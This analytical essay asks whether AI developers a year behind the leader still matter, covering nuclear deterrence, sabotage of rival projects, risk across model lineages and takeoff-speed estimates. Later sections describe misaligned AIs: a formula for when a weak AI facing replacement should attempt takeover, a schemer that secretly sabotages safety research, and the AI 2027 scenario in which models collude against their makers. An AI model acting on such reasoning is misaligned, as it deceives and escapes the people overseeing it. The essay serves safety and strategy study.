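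Goldstein and Salib doubt that hacking would be easy, because the nuclear weapons themselves are not networked and their basic technology dates from the 1940s and 1950s. They worry more about what a frightened follower would do. It could let more officers order a launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

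Iskander Rehman notes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, and that North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system. He also expects AI to help the side that is hiding its forces, for instance with drones that imitate submarines, so neither side will keep a decisive lead for long or be sure it has one.

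A leader probably couldn't become confident within twelve months that it could disarm the follower, though an unexpected advance in cyberattack could prove this wrong. The follower would still matter, but partly because it would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly. It lasted just over four years, about four times as long as the lead considered here.

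The American nuclear monopoly did not bring domination. Most of the bombs had a yield of around 20 kilotons, roughly that of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and there were still fewer than 100 in 1948. Slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters, some of them jets, and it isn't clear that enough would have got through to cripple a large industrial country. Mass production came only after the monopoly ended. In June 1948, almost three years into the monopoly, Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded with an airlift.

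American leaders also had reasons for restraint unrelated to the size of the arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked strike, and they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) calls the influence the bomb brought unparalleled, but the arms race that followed put the United States in more danger than ever before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

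The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon for years and still not control its main rival, if it has few of the weapons and the rival is strong in other ways. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow, almost at once. Automated research also raises the worry that AI will improve AI, whereas having the bomb didn't help anyone design the next one. An American government with thousands of bombs in 1946, and better ones every month, might have behaved differently.

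In another respect the comparison understates a follower's strength. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons when the American monopoly began, while China and Russia already have large arsenals. An AI leader would therefore have to defeat a nuclear deterrent that the United States did not face in 1945.

The leader might also not know how long its lead had lasted. American and British weather aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Rehman points out that nothing similar would reveal a rival's first superintelligence. This is a problem for followers too, because they may fail to react to a breakthrough they can't see.

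### Sabotage before the gap opens

A follower can act before it finds out whether its deterrent survives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that the threat of sabotage will deter such bids. They call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The follower has reason to act because it would be in danger whether the leader controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

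The follower would start by spying to learn what to target. Its hackers, or insiders it had bribed or blackmailed, could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the leader might not realise that anyone had interfered. If sabotage didn't work, the follower could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

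Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader would struggle to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground takes three to five times as long, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and doesn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. A follower twelve months behind would catch up if it delayed the leader by twelve months, provided the leader didn't wreck the follower's project in return.

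Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would be credible, because the leader can deter the attack. In 2018, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on an American data centre could lead to nuclear war. This is a serious problem for the whole argument that followers remain independent powers, because a leader with nuclear weapons can use them to deter attacks on its computers, just as a follower can use them to deter attacks on its territory.

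Critics of deterrence add that a leader can advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, and that it can rebuild damaged data centres or spread its training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a clear line, which is when a large fleet of AIs does AI research without people. They also argue that vague threats can work. For example, nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how bad an attack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

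The line helps only if the follower has time to act after the leader crosses it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which sets out the conditions the scheme has to meet, David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Sabotage is most useful to a follower in the middle of this range, because it comes too late in a takeoff of days, and in a takeoff of decades the gap may never grow large enough to justify a war.

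Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter the leader. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, object that a country which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the leader by making it spend money on protection or choose less alarming methods. Slowing the leader is a more modest aim than deterring it, but may be enough for the follower.

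However, protecting AI projects could make things worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, followers would have only missile strikes left to threaten. The leader's AI would presumably help with that protection, so followers might lose the ability to hack or infiltrate just as they needed it more.

Other RAND researchers want to make countries less afraid of coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States deter AI-fuelled conflict through resilience instead of an all-out race. Related RAND work suggests that firms or nations that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption it causes. This is plausible for a follower whose institutions remain intact through the leader's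 first year or two.

### The state and its developers

Nuclear weapons and the ability to carry out sabotage keep a government powerful, but they do very little for its AI companies. Other governments still have to take Russia into account even though its AI industry is weak. If China used the threat of sabotage to win an agreement from the United States, the agreement would probably limit Chinese projects too, and the Chinese developer Moonshot might have to stop training new models.

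A government has reasons to want its own line of AI models. It could use them to hide its missile launchers and defend its networks, and it wouldn't depend on a rival that could cut off access. But a model for these jobs may not need to be close to the frontier, and a government could also get one by copying or theft. A few companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, also have bargaining power, but it comes from their position in the supply chain rather than from AI models.

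Deterrence does not help a follower in the leader's own country. Amazon and Anthropic are under the same government, and no state will threaten nuclear war to keep Amazon's models competitive. If Amazon were a year behind when Anthropic automated its research, Amazon's models would matter only if the gap were small enough that customers or the government still wanted them.

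## The view that followers matter because they can lose control of dangerous systems

Even if nobody wanted Amazon's models, Amazon could still build a dangerous one and lose control of it. For people who worry mainly about uncontrolled systems, this is why followers matter. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some catastrophic harms require a fixed level of capability, however far ahead the leader is.
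2. Training an AI to any given level keeps getting cheaper, so more developers reach that level over time.
3. Each of those developers may lose control of its system.
4. A careful leader therefore does not make the world safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. He expected weaker and weaker developers to gain this ability because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the strong developers held back, he argued, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

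That timetable now looks slow, because several followers' models are within about eight months of the public frontier. But none of these models can destroy the world, and the lags may be very different by the time one can.

The argument starts from the claim that a system's danger depends on its absolute ability. A virus designed by an AI is no less deadly because another company has a better AI, unless the better AI can help stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts part of this, since a system can do serious harm without beating people at everything. One specialised skill, or access to something important, may be enough. But it adds that this doesn't show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Showing that would require a believable path to a permanent outcome and an explanation of why safeguards and survivors wouldn't reverse it. Yudkowsky's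 own example is an AI that orders proteins by email and uses them to start building nanotechnology, which is far beyond moderate capability. So there is probably a level of capability below which a system couldn't cause such a catastrophe, but nobody knows how high it is.

There is better evidence for the second step. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two trends that make a given level of AI performance cost less each year. A dollar buys more computing operations, and training algorithms get more performance from those operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

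By some estimates, the price of AI computing halves about every two years, and the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months. If both trends held for a dangerous system, its training cost would fall about 3.6-fold a year. A system that cost the leader $10 billion would cost a follower $2.8 billion a year later and about $220 million after three years. The trends might not hold, and a follower also needs engineers who can manage a huge training run. But if the leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, the follower doesn't have to train anything.

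The third step requires only one careless or unlucky developer. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, one laboratory may decide not to deploy an AI with questionable safety, but another may choose differently.

Yudkowsky concluded that the leader can't just build a weak, safe AI, because that wouldn't stop a follower such as Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He argued that the leader would have to carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power the leader would need. An AI powerful enough to do this could also kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong.

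### Adding up the risk

It makes sense to count this risk by lineage of models, because a flaw can pass from one generation to the next. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with the philosopher, gives the example of a future GPT-8 that secretly pursues its own goals while designing GPT-9. GPT-8 could pass those goals on to GPT-9, so one bad model could corrupt the whole lineage.

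Suppose each lineage has probability *p* of causing a disaster and the lineages are independent. The chance that all *n* of them avoid disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2%, the total risk of a disaster is 2% for one lineage, 9.6% for five and 33% for twenty. With 35 lineages, a disaster is more likely than not.

With five lineages at 2% risk each, the total risk falls only from 9.6% to 7.8% if the leader makes its own perfectly safe. If the leader stays at 2% but helps the four followers cut their risk to 1% each, the total falls to 5.9%. On these figures, a leader would do more good by sharing a partly effective safety method than by perfecting its own system and keeping the method secret.

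The 2% is an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. A follower hurrying to catch up, or one with few safety researchers, could easily be riskier than the leader. On the other hand, the 33% is calculated as if nobody learns anything along the way. A near miss at one company would probably lead governments to tighten the rules for the others, which would make 33% too high if the twenty lineages became dangerous over several years. There would be less time to react if they all became dangerous within a few months of each other.

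### When lineages share a flaw

The calculation also assumes that the lineages fail independently, and they probably wouldn't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that because only a few developers can afford to build cutting-edge models, many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones and share their flaws and security holes. Followers may also inherit the leader's flaws if they copy its methods or train on its outputs.

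A simple way to include this is to split each lineage's 2% risk between a shared flaw, which makes every lineage fail, and a flaw of its own. If the shared risk is *s* and the separate risk is *u*, the chance of at least one disaster among *n* lineages is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)ⁿ.

| Number of lineages | All risk separate | About half shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
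| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

If all the risk comes from a possible flaw that every lineage shares, twenty lineages are no more likely to cause a disaster than the leader alone. But if the flaw is real, all twenty fail, and no sound lineage is left to help deal with the others.

Correlated failures matter to anyone who hopes that one company's AI will guard against another's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, a disaster happens once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, it happens 10% of the time. Correlation therefore raises the risk when every safeguard has to fail, but lowers it when one bad lineage of AI systems is enough to cause a disaster.

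Another advantage of variety is that AI systems with different goals would have less reason to collude. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore suggests training systems so that their goals are unlikely to match. The suggestion is about systems that one developer uses to watch each other, but the same reasoning should apply to systems from different companies.

A leader would usually run into a shared flaw before its followers did, and it could warn them if it noticed the flaw in time and was willing to tell competitors about it.

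### The leader gets there first

The main objection to this view is that the leader reaches each dangerous level of capability before anyone else. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on computing, because the improvements that make old capabilities cheaper also give those developers new ones. If systems at some level are very hard to control, the leader will probably lose control of one before any follower has built one. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

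How much this reduces the importance of followers depends on how likely the leader is to fail. If five lineages each have a 2% risk of disaster, the total risk is 9.6%. The followers account for 7.6 percentage points of that, because the leader avoids disaster 98% of the time and the followers then have their own chances to fail. If the risk is 90% per lineage, the leader accounts for 90 points and all the followers together can't add more than 10.

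Yudkowsky is much closer to the 90% case, since he thinks present methods are not on course to stop a powerful AI from killing everyone. On his assumptions, followers matter mainly because they prevent the leader from moving slowly. Someone who thinks developers will usually keep control has more reason to worry about what the followers themselves will build.

The leader also may not be first at everything. Kimi K3 launched ahead of the best American models in front-end coding, and a follower could likewise be the first to reach a dangerous skill. A follower could also be first if the leader recognised the danger and chose to stop before reaching it.

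A system other than the strongest one could also cause the catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) questions the common assumption that the danger depends on a "concentrated take-off", in which one group ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else.

If the leader gets past a dangerous level of capability safely, that is only limited reassurance that the next developer will too, because the follower may have trained its system differently or tested it less. But a twelve-month lead gives the leader a year to understand the danger and prepare for other systems like its own.

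### Why a weak system might act early

A follower's misaligned system (one with goals its developer didn't intend) might be too weak to escape or seize power, but its chances could get worse if it waits. Its developer will probably replace it within months, and the leader's systems may soon be good enough to stop it.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that when success is uncertain, an AI's choice depends on how bad failure would be and on the best it could expect if it behaved. This can be written as a simple inequality. Let *W* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of behaving well. If *q* is the probability of success, the attempt is worthwhile when *qW* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *B*, which means that

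*q* > (*B* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

Suppose *W* is 100 and *F* is 0. If the AI expects good behaviour to be worth 20, it needs more than a 20% chance of success. If it expects its developer to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, good behaviour may be worth only 1, and any chance above 1% is enough. If it will lose everything either way, *B* equals *F*, and any chance above zero is enough.

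A system that wants to preserve its influence has other options, though. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* looks at misaligned AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It opens with a story about one called CoCo-Q, which has automated software engineering at a leading laboratory. CoCo-Q finds security holes in its data centre but no plan good enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

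CoCo-Q's caution makes sense if it gains something by behaving well. A successor might share its goals or reward it for its help, although Redwood Research thinks that two misaligned models would often have different goals. Redwood proposes that companies make good behaviour more rewarding by paying such a system to reveal its misalignment and help with safety. A foundation would spend the money on the system's behalf. A follower could make the same offer, but it would work only if the AI believed that people would keep their promise.

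Carlsmith's reasoning also assumes that the AI chooses rationally and judges its chances fairly well. A system that overestimated itself might act when the odds were against it. An AI might also get human help, and it would need only one accomplice. *Safety Cases* reports a survey of thirty people in which 17% said they wouldn't report a misaligned AI that threatened to make them suffer later. Two said they would break into an office to help steal a drive for it. The sample was tiny, though, and the question was hypothetical.

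If weak systems do act early, more attempts will come from followers, and more of the attempts will fail. Some failures would be easy to deal with, as in Carlsmith's example of a laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers would be much harder to remove. An early failure could therefore be a useful warning or the start of a long-lasting problem, depending on how far the system got.

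### The Chinese system in *AI 2027*

A weak misaligned system could also bargain with a stronger one, as happens in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the main follower is DeepCent, in China. In late 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is only a few months behind. The story has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain slows down.

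If OpenBrain keeps racing, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, partly because its own experts have warned of misalignment, but the American president refuses. DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too. In early 2028 it is only mildly superhuman and much weaker than Agent-5, but it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems agree to support each other against the humans.

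Each AI then persuades its country to build more weapons. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. People think Consensus-1 will serve America and China, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to a more transparent design, and loses its lead. To restore the lead, the president effectively closes the five next-best American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The American followers lose their independence, but DeepCent survives because it is in another country.

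DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick solution that only seems to work. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, OpenBrain's superintelligence, which does obey its makers. DeepCent-2 admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. For an extra few percent, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state. Around 2030, a coup the two AIs have planned for years brings the government down.

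DeepCent-2 matters in both endings because the Chinese state has given it influence over an army, factories and computing power, and because Agent-5 and Safer-4 would both rather make a deal than fight. It doesn't launch a catastrophe of its own in either ending. The scenario combines the second and third views of followers, since China is still an independent power but the AI that does the bargaining isn't working for China.

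The slowdown ending is a fictional counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument. A follower completely loses control of its AI, and humanity survives because the leader has a stronger AI that obeys it. But the result depends partly on luck. A few months earlier, OpenBrain's researchers ask Safer-3 to describe the most dangerous thing it could do, and it gives them plans for mirror life, an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. DeepCent-1 is nearly as capable at the time, so it could presumably have made similar plans.

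DeepCent also makes the leader less careful. In both endings, OpenBrain's people have doubts about their own AI but continue partly because DeepCent is so close behind. A leader twelve months ahead could spend several months fixing its system and still be in front.

The scenario shows how a lagging system could matter without attacking anyone, but it isn't evidence that a real follower's AI would be misaligned or that two AIs could reach a secret agreement and keep it. Kokotajlo and Alexander drew on trends, wargames and expert feedback, but they chose the AIs' goals themselves. They describe their forecast through 2026 as substantially more grounded than what comes after, and they thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they imagined.

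The AI Futures Project's later work still includes followers. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. In the team's preferred future, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Such a ban would restrain followers as well as the leader, as the argument about lineages requires.

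A follower twelve months behind would have a much smaller role in *AI 2027*. In December 2027, when Agent-5 is winning the American government's trust, the follower would have roughly what OpenBrain had a year earlier, a model that could double the pace of algorithmic research. That model would be too weak to bargain with a superintelligence. Agent-5 would still have to take account of the Chinese government and its nuclear weapons, but for some months no Chinese AI would be capable of making a deal with it.

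## How takeoff speed turns months of lag into a capability gap

In *AI 2027*, a follower twelve months behind has an AI too weak to bargain with the leader's, because the leader improves so much during those months. Calculating the capability gap from the lag takes only simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how the leader's pace changes.

If a follower reaches every level of capability exactly twelve months after the leader, the capability gap between them is whatever the leader has gained in the past twelve months. The gap is therefore larger when the leader has progressed faster over that period.

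To put numbers on this, let one year of progress be the amount by which AI improved in a typical year of the early 2020s. If *v* is the leader's pace in these units, so that *v* = 3 means three times as fast as then, and *T* is the lag in years, the gap at time *t* is

G(t) = ∫ v(s) ds, from s = t − T to s = t.

The capability gap is the leader's average pace during the lag times the length of the lag. Kokotajlo's rule for military technology multiplies a speedup by a lag, which is the special case where the pace stays constant.

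The gap changes at the rate v(t) − v(t − T), so it widens only while the leader is progressing faster than it was twelve months earlier. A leader progressing at a constant speed, however high, keeps its advantage without adding to it.

Real followers won't retrace the leader's path exactly. One with fewer chips might take 20% longer over each stage. If it started twelve months behind, a stretch that took the leader twelve months would take it 14.4, and its lag would grow to 14.4 months. Copying shortens the lag by letting a follower skip some of the work.

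### Four paths for the leader

If the leader's pace stays at 1, a twelve-month lag remains equal to one year of progress. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a company is a year behind.

Now suppose that the leader automates its research and its pace rises at once from 1 to 3. The gap widens gradually over the next year. After six months it is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 years of progress, because the leader has spent half of the previous twelve months at the old pace and half at the new one. After twelve months the gap reaches 3 years and stops growing, because the follower has automated its own research and is moving at the same speed. If the pace rises to 10 instead, the gap levels off at 10 years.

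A leader whose AI keeps improving its own research might accelerate throughout the year. Suppose its pace doubles every three months, from 1 at the start to 16 at the end. After *s* years the pace is 16ˢ, so the progress made over the whole year is

∫ 16ˢ ds from 0 to 1 = (16 − 1) / ln 16 ≈ 5.4 years.

For a follower three months behind, the sum covers only the last quarter of the year, when the pace rises from 8 to 16. It comes to (16 − 8) / ln 16, or about 2.9 years. This follower has a quarter of the twelve-month follower's lag but more than half of its gap, because most of the progress is recent. Rapid acceleration is therefore bad for all followers, and a shorter lag reduces the gap less than proportionally.

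In the last case, the leader accelerates as before but hits a ceiling at the end of the year, perhaps because nobody can find better algorithms. The follower reaches the same ceiling twelve months later, which closes the gap completely. Because the follower has to go through the slow part of the path first, it still has 2.9 of the 5.4 years to make up after nine months, and it covers them in the final three. A leader that judged its safety by how quickly the follower was gaining would underestimate, for most of the year, how soon the follower would catch up.

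In this example, the gap stays above four years for about eight months. That may be long enough for the leader to do something irreversible, which is what Bostrom's argument requires. The gap also closes only if the follower is free to continue, so an agreement that stopped both developers on the same day would preserve it.

### An estimate of the first year

This arithmetic doesn't show which path is likely, but Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate that in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating progress in which AI improves the algorithms and data used to build AI, without needing more chips.

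Their simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research. They take this to mean that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much research labour. Better AI then supplies more labour, the labour improves the software, and the improved software makes better AI. Three numbers control how far this goes:

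- The initial speedup is how much faster software improves just after automation than it did between 2020 and 2024. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, *r*, describe a contest between two effects. Each improvement supplies more and better researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, the median is 1.2, and the chance of acceleration at the start is about 60%.
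- The distance to the limit is how much more efficient software can become before nobody can improve it further. The range is 6 to 16 factors of ten, and *r* falls towards zero as software approaches the limit.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of progress fitted into one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. At least three years of progress fitted into four months in about 40% of runs, and at least ten years did in about 10%.

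These figures are close to the odds for the capability gap, because when a follower twelve months behind automates its research, the leader has had a year of automated research. For a follower four months behind, the four-month figures apply, and the chance of a three-year gap is still about 40%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

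Readers can also work through the simulation by hand. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2 to the power of *p*(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra labour speeds up research. An eightfold speedup from 900 times the labour implies a *p* of about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency was doubling every three months before automation, so the eightfold speedup cuts the first doubling to about 11 days.

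If *r* is at its median of 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, the leader gets through about 22 doublings in the first year, or roughly five and a half years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to extra computing, so those doublings amount to a little under three years of overall progress.

This middle case is less explosive than the name suggests. Progress is fastest about two months in, at only about 13% above its starting speed, and then slows because *r* drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Nearly all the gain comes from the initial jump, and half of it arrives in the first four months.

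The gap later shrinks. By the end of the second year, the follower has been through the same burst while the leader has added only three or four more doublings, so the gap is down to about five months' worth of progress. A run with middle values isn't the average of all runs, and a higher *r* would keep the leader accelerating for longer. Still, it is plausible that a follower could be far behind for months and then nearly level, even if takeoff doesn't last decades.

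### How much weight the estimate can bear

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and tell readers not to trust its exact numbers. The inputs are partly guesses. The initial speedup, for example, is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much full automation would speed up AI progress, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, averaging 5. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, the average was 14. These averages imply a speedup of 10 or 28 times for software alone, a nearly threefold difference that depends on how the question was asked.

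The distance to the limit is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden think training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one depends on how much further efficiency could improve after that, which is largely guesswork.

Forethought assumes that the company never pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or consider the legal risks. A careful leader would take longer, and its lead over a follower with fewer scruples would shrink. Growth in computing power, which the simulation holds constant, would have the opposite effect. If it continued at its recent rate, it would add about half a year of progress to each year, and more if the extra chips also ran more automated researchers.

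Davidson and Houlden rule out 30 years of AI progress in one year unless someone finds a new way of building AI, because it would require about 30 tenfold improvements in software. Kokotajlo's military argument could still hold, since it depends on a 30-year lead in technology generally, and a few years of AI progress could produce systems that design weapons much faster than people do. But the argument becomes harder to make for a leader only twelve months ahead, because the thirtyfold speedup would have to occur in weapons development without occurring in AI itself.

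### The faster forecast behind *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, uses a different method. It estimates how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed them up. It assumes the first milestone arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
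|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | not applicable |

A superhuman coder does the programming for AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments. Getting from the first to the second takes four years of human work, or around four months at 5 to 25 times human speed.

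When the leader reaches superintelligence in April 2028, a follower twelve months behind has had a superhuman coder for one month and still needs people to direct its research. A follower six months behind has a superhuman researcher and is one month away from a superintelligent one.

Davidson interprets this scenario to mean that a developer six months behind the leader would trail by about six factors of ten in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that gap equals about six years of progress at the recent pace. The leader would make that progress in six months, averaging about 12 times the recent pace. A twelve-month lag would mean an even larger gap.

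Forethought quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase could yield 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million superhuman ones. The follower would still have something like the original 30,000, a far larger research staff than any company has today but badly outmatched by the leader's.

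The forecast is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is June 2027 to beyond 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence, and 2.4 to a million years for the last stretch of human-only research. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Four outside forecasters, whose estimates they include, expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take 0.55 years instead of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median. A millionfold gap from a six-month lag is therefore a serious possibility, but it is near the fast end of the estimates.

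### What twelve months are worth today

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a months-long study by the evaluation group METR of how AI was affecting the pace of research inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If this pace holds, a twelve-month lag already amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

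Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks the developers behind it still matter.

A more open measure for public models is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate in METR's tests. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend, if the leader's best model could manage 30-hour tasks, the best model of a follower a year behind would manage three-hour tasks.

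At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, twelve months of lag meant a capability gap of only a factor of 3.3. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of computing budgets. In November 2026, however, METR researchers still described rapid improvement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Most current followers are less than a year behind, but each month of lag now leaves them with a larger capability gap than it used to.

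The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of 10% would put the twelve-month factor between 8 and 13. The task lengths were much less certain and could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the ratio between leader and follower.

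### Why task length doesn't measure power

A tenfold difference in task length does not make the leader ten times as capable, let alone ten times as powerful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The scale is more regular above half an hour, so comparing current models with each other makes more sense than comparing them with old ones.

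Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. In other fields the leader may be pulling away more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests included some tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

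Ordinary work is messier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world task lengths grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continues, a year's lag is worth much less than a factor of ten in practical work. The slower growth is needed for this conclusion, because making every model's tasks 33 times shorter would leave a follower just as far behind.

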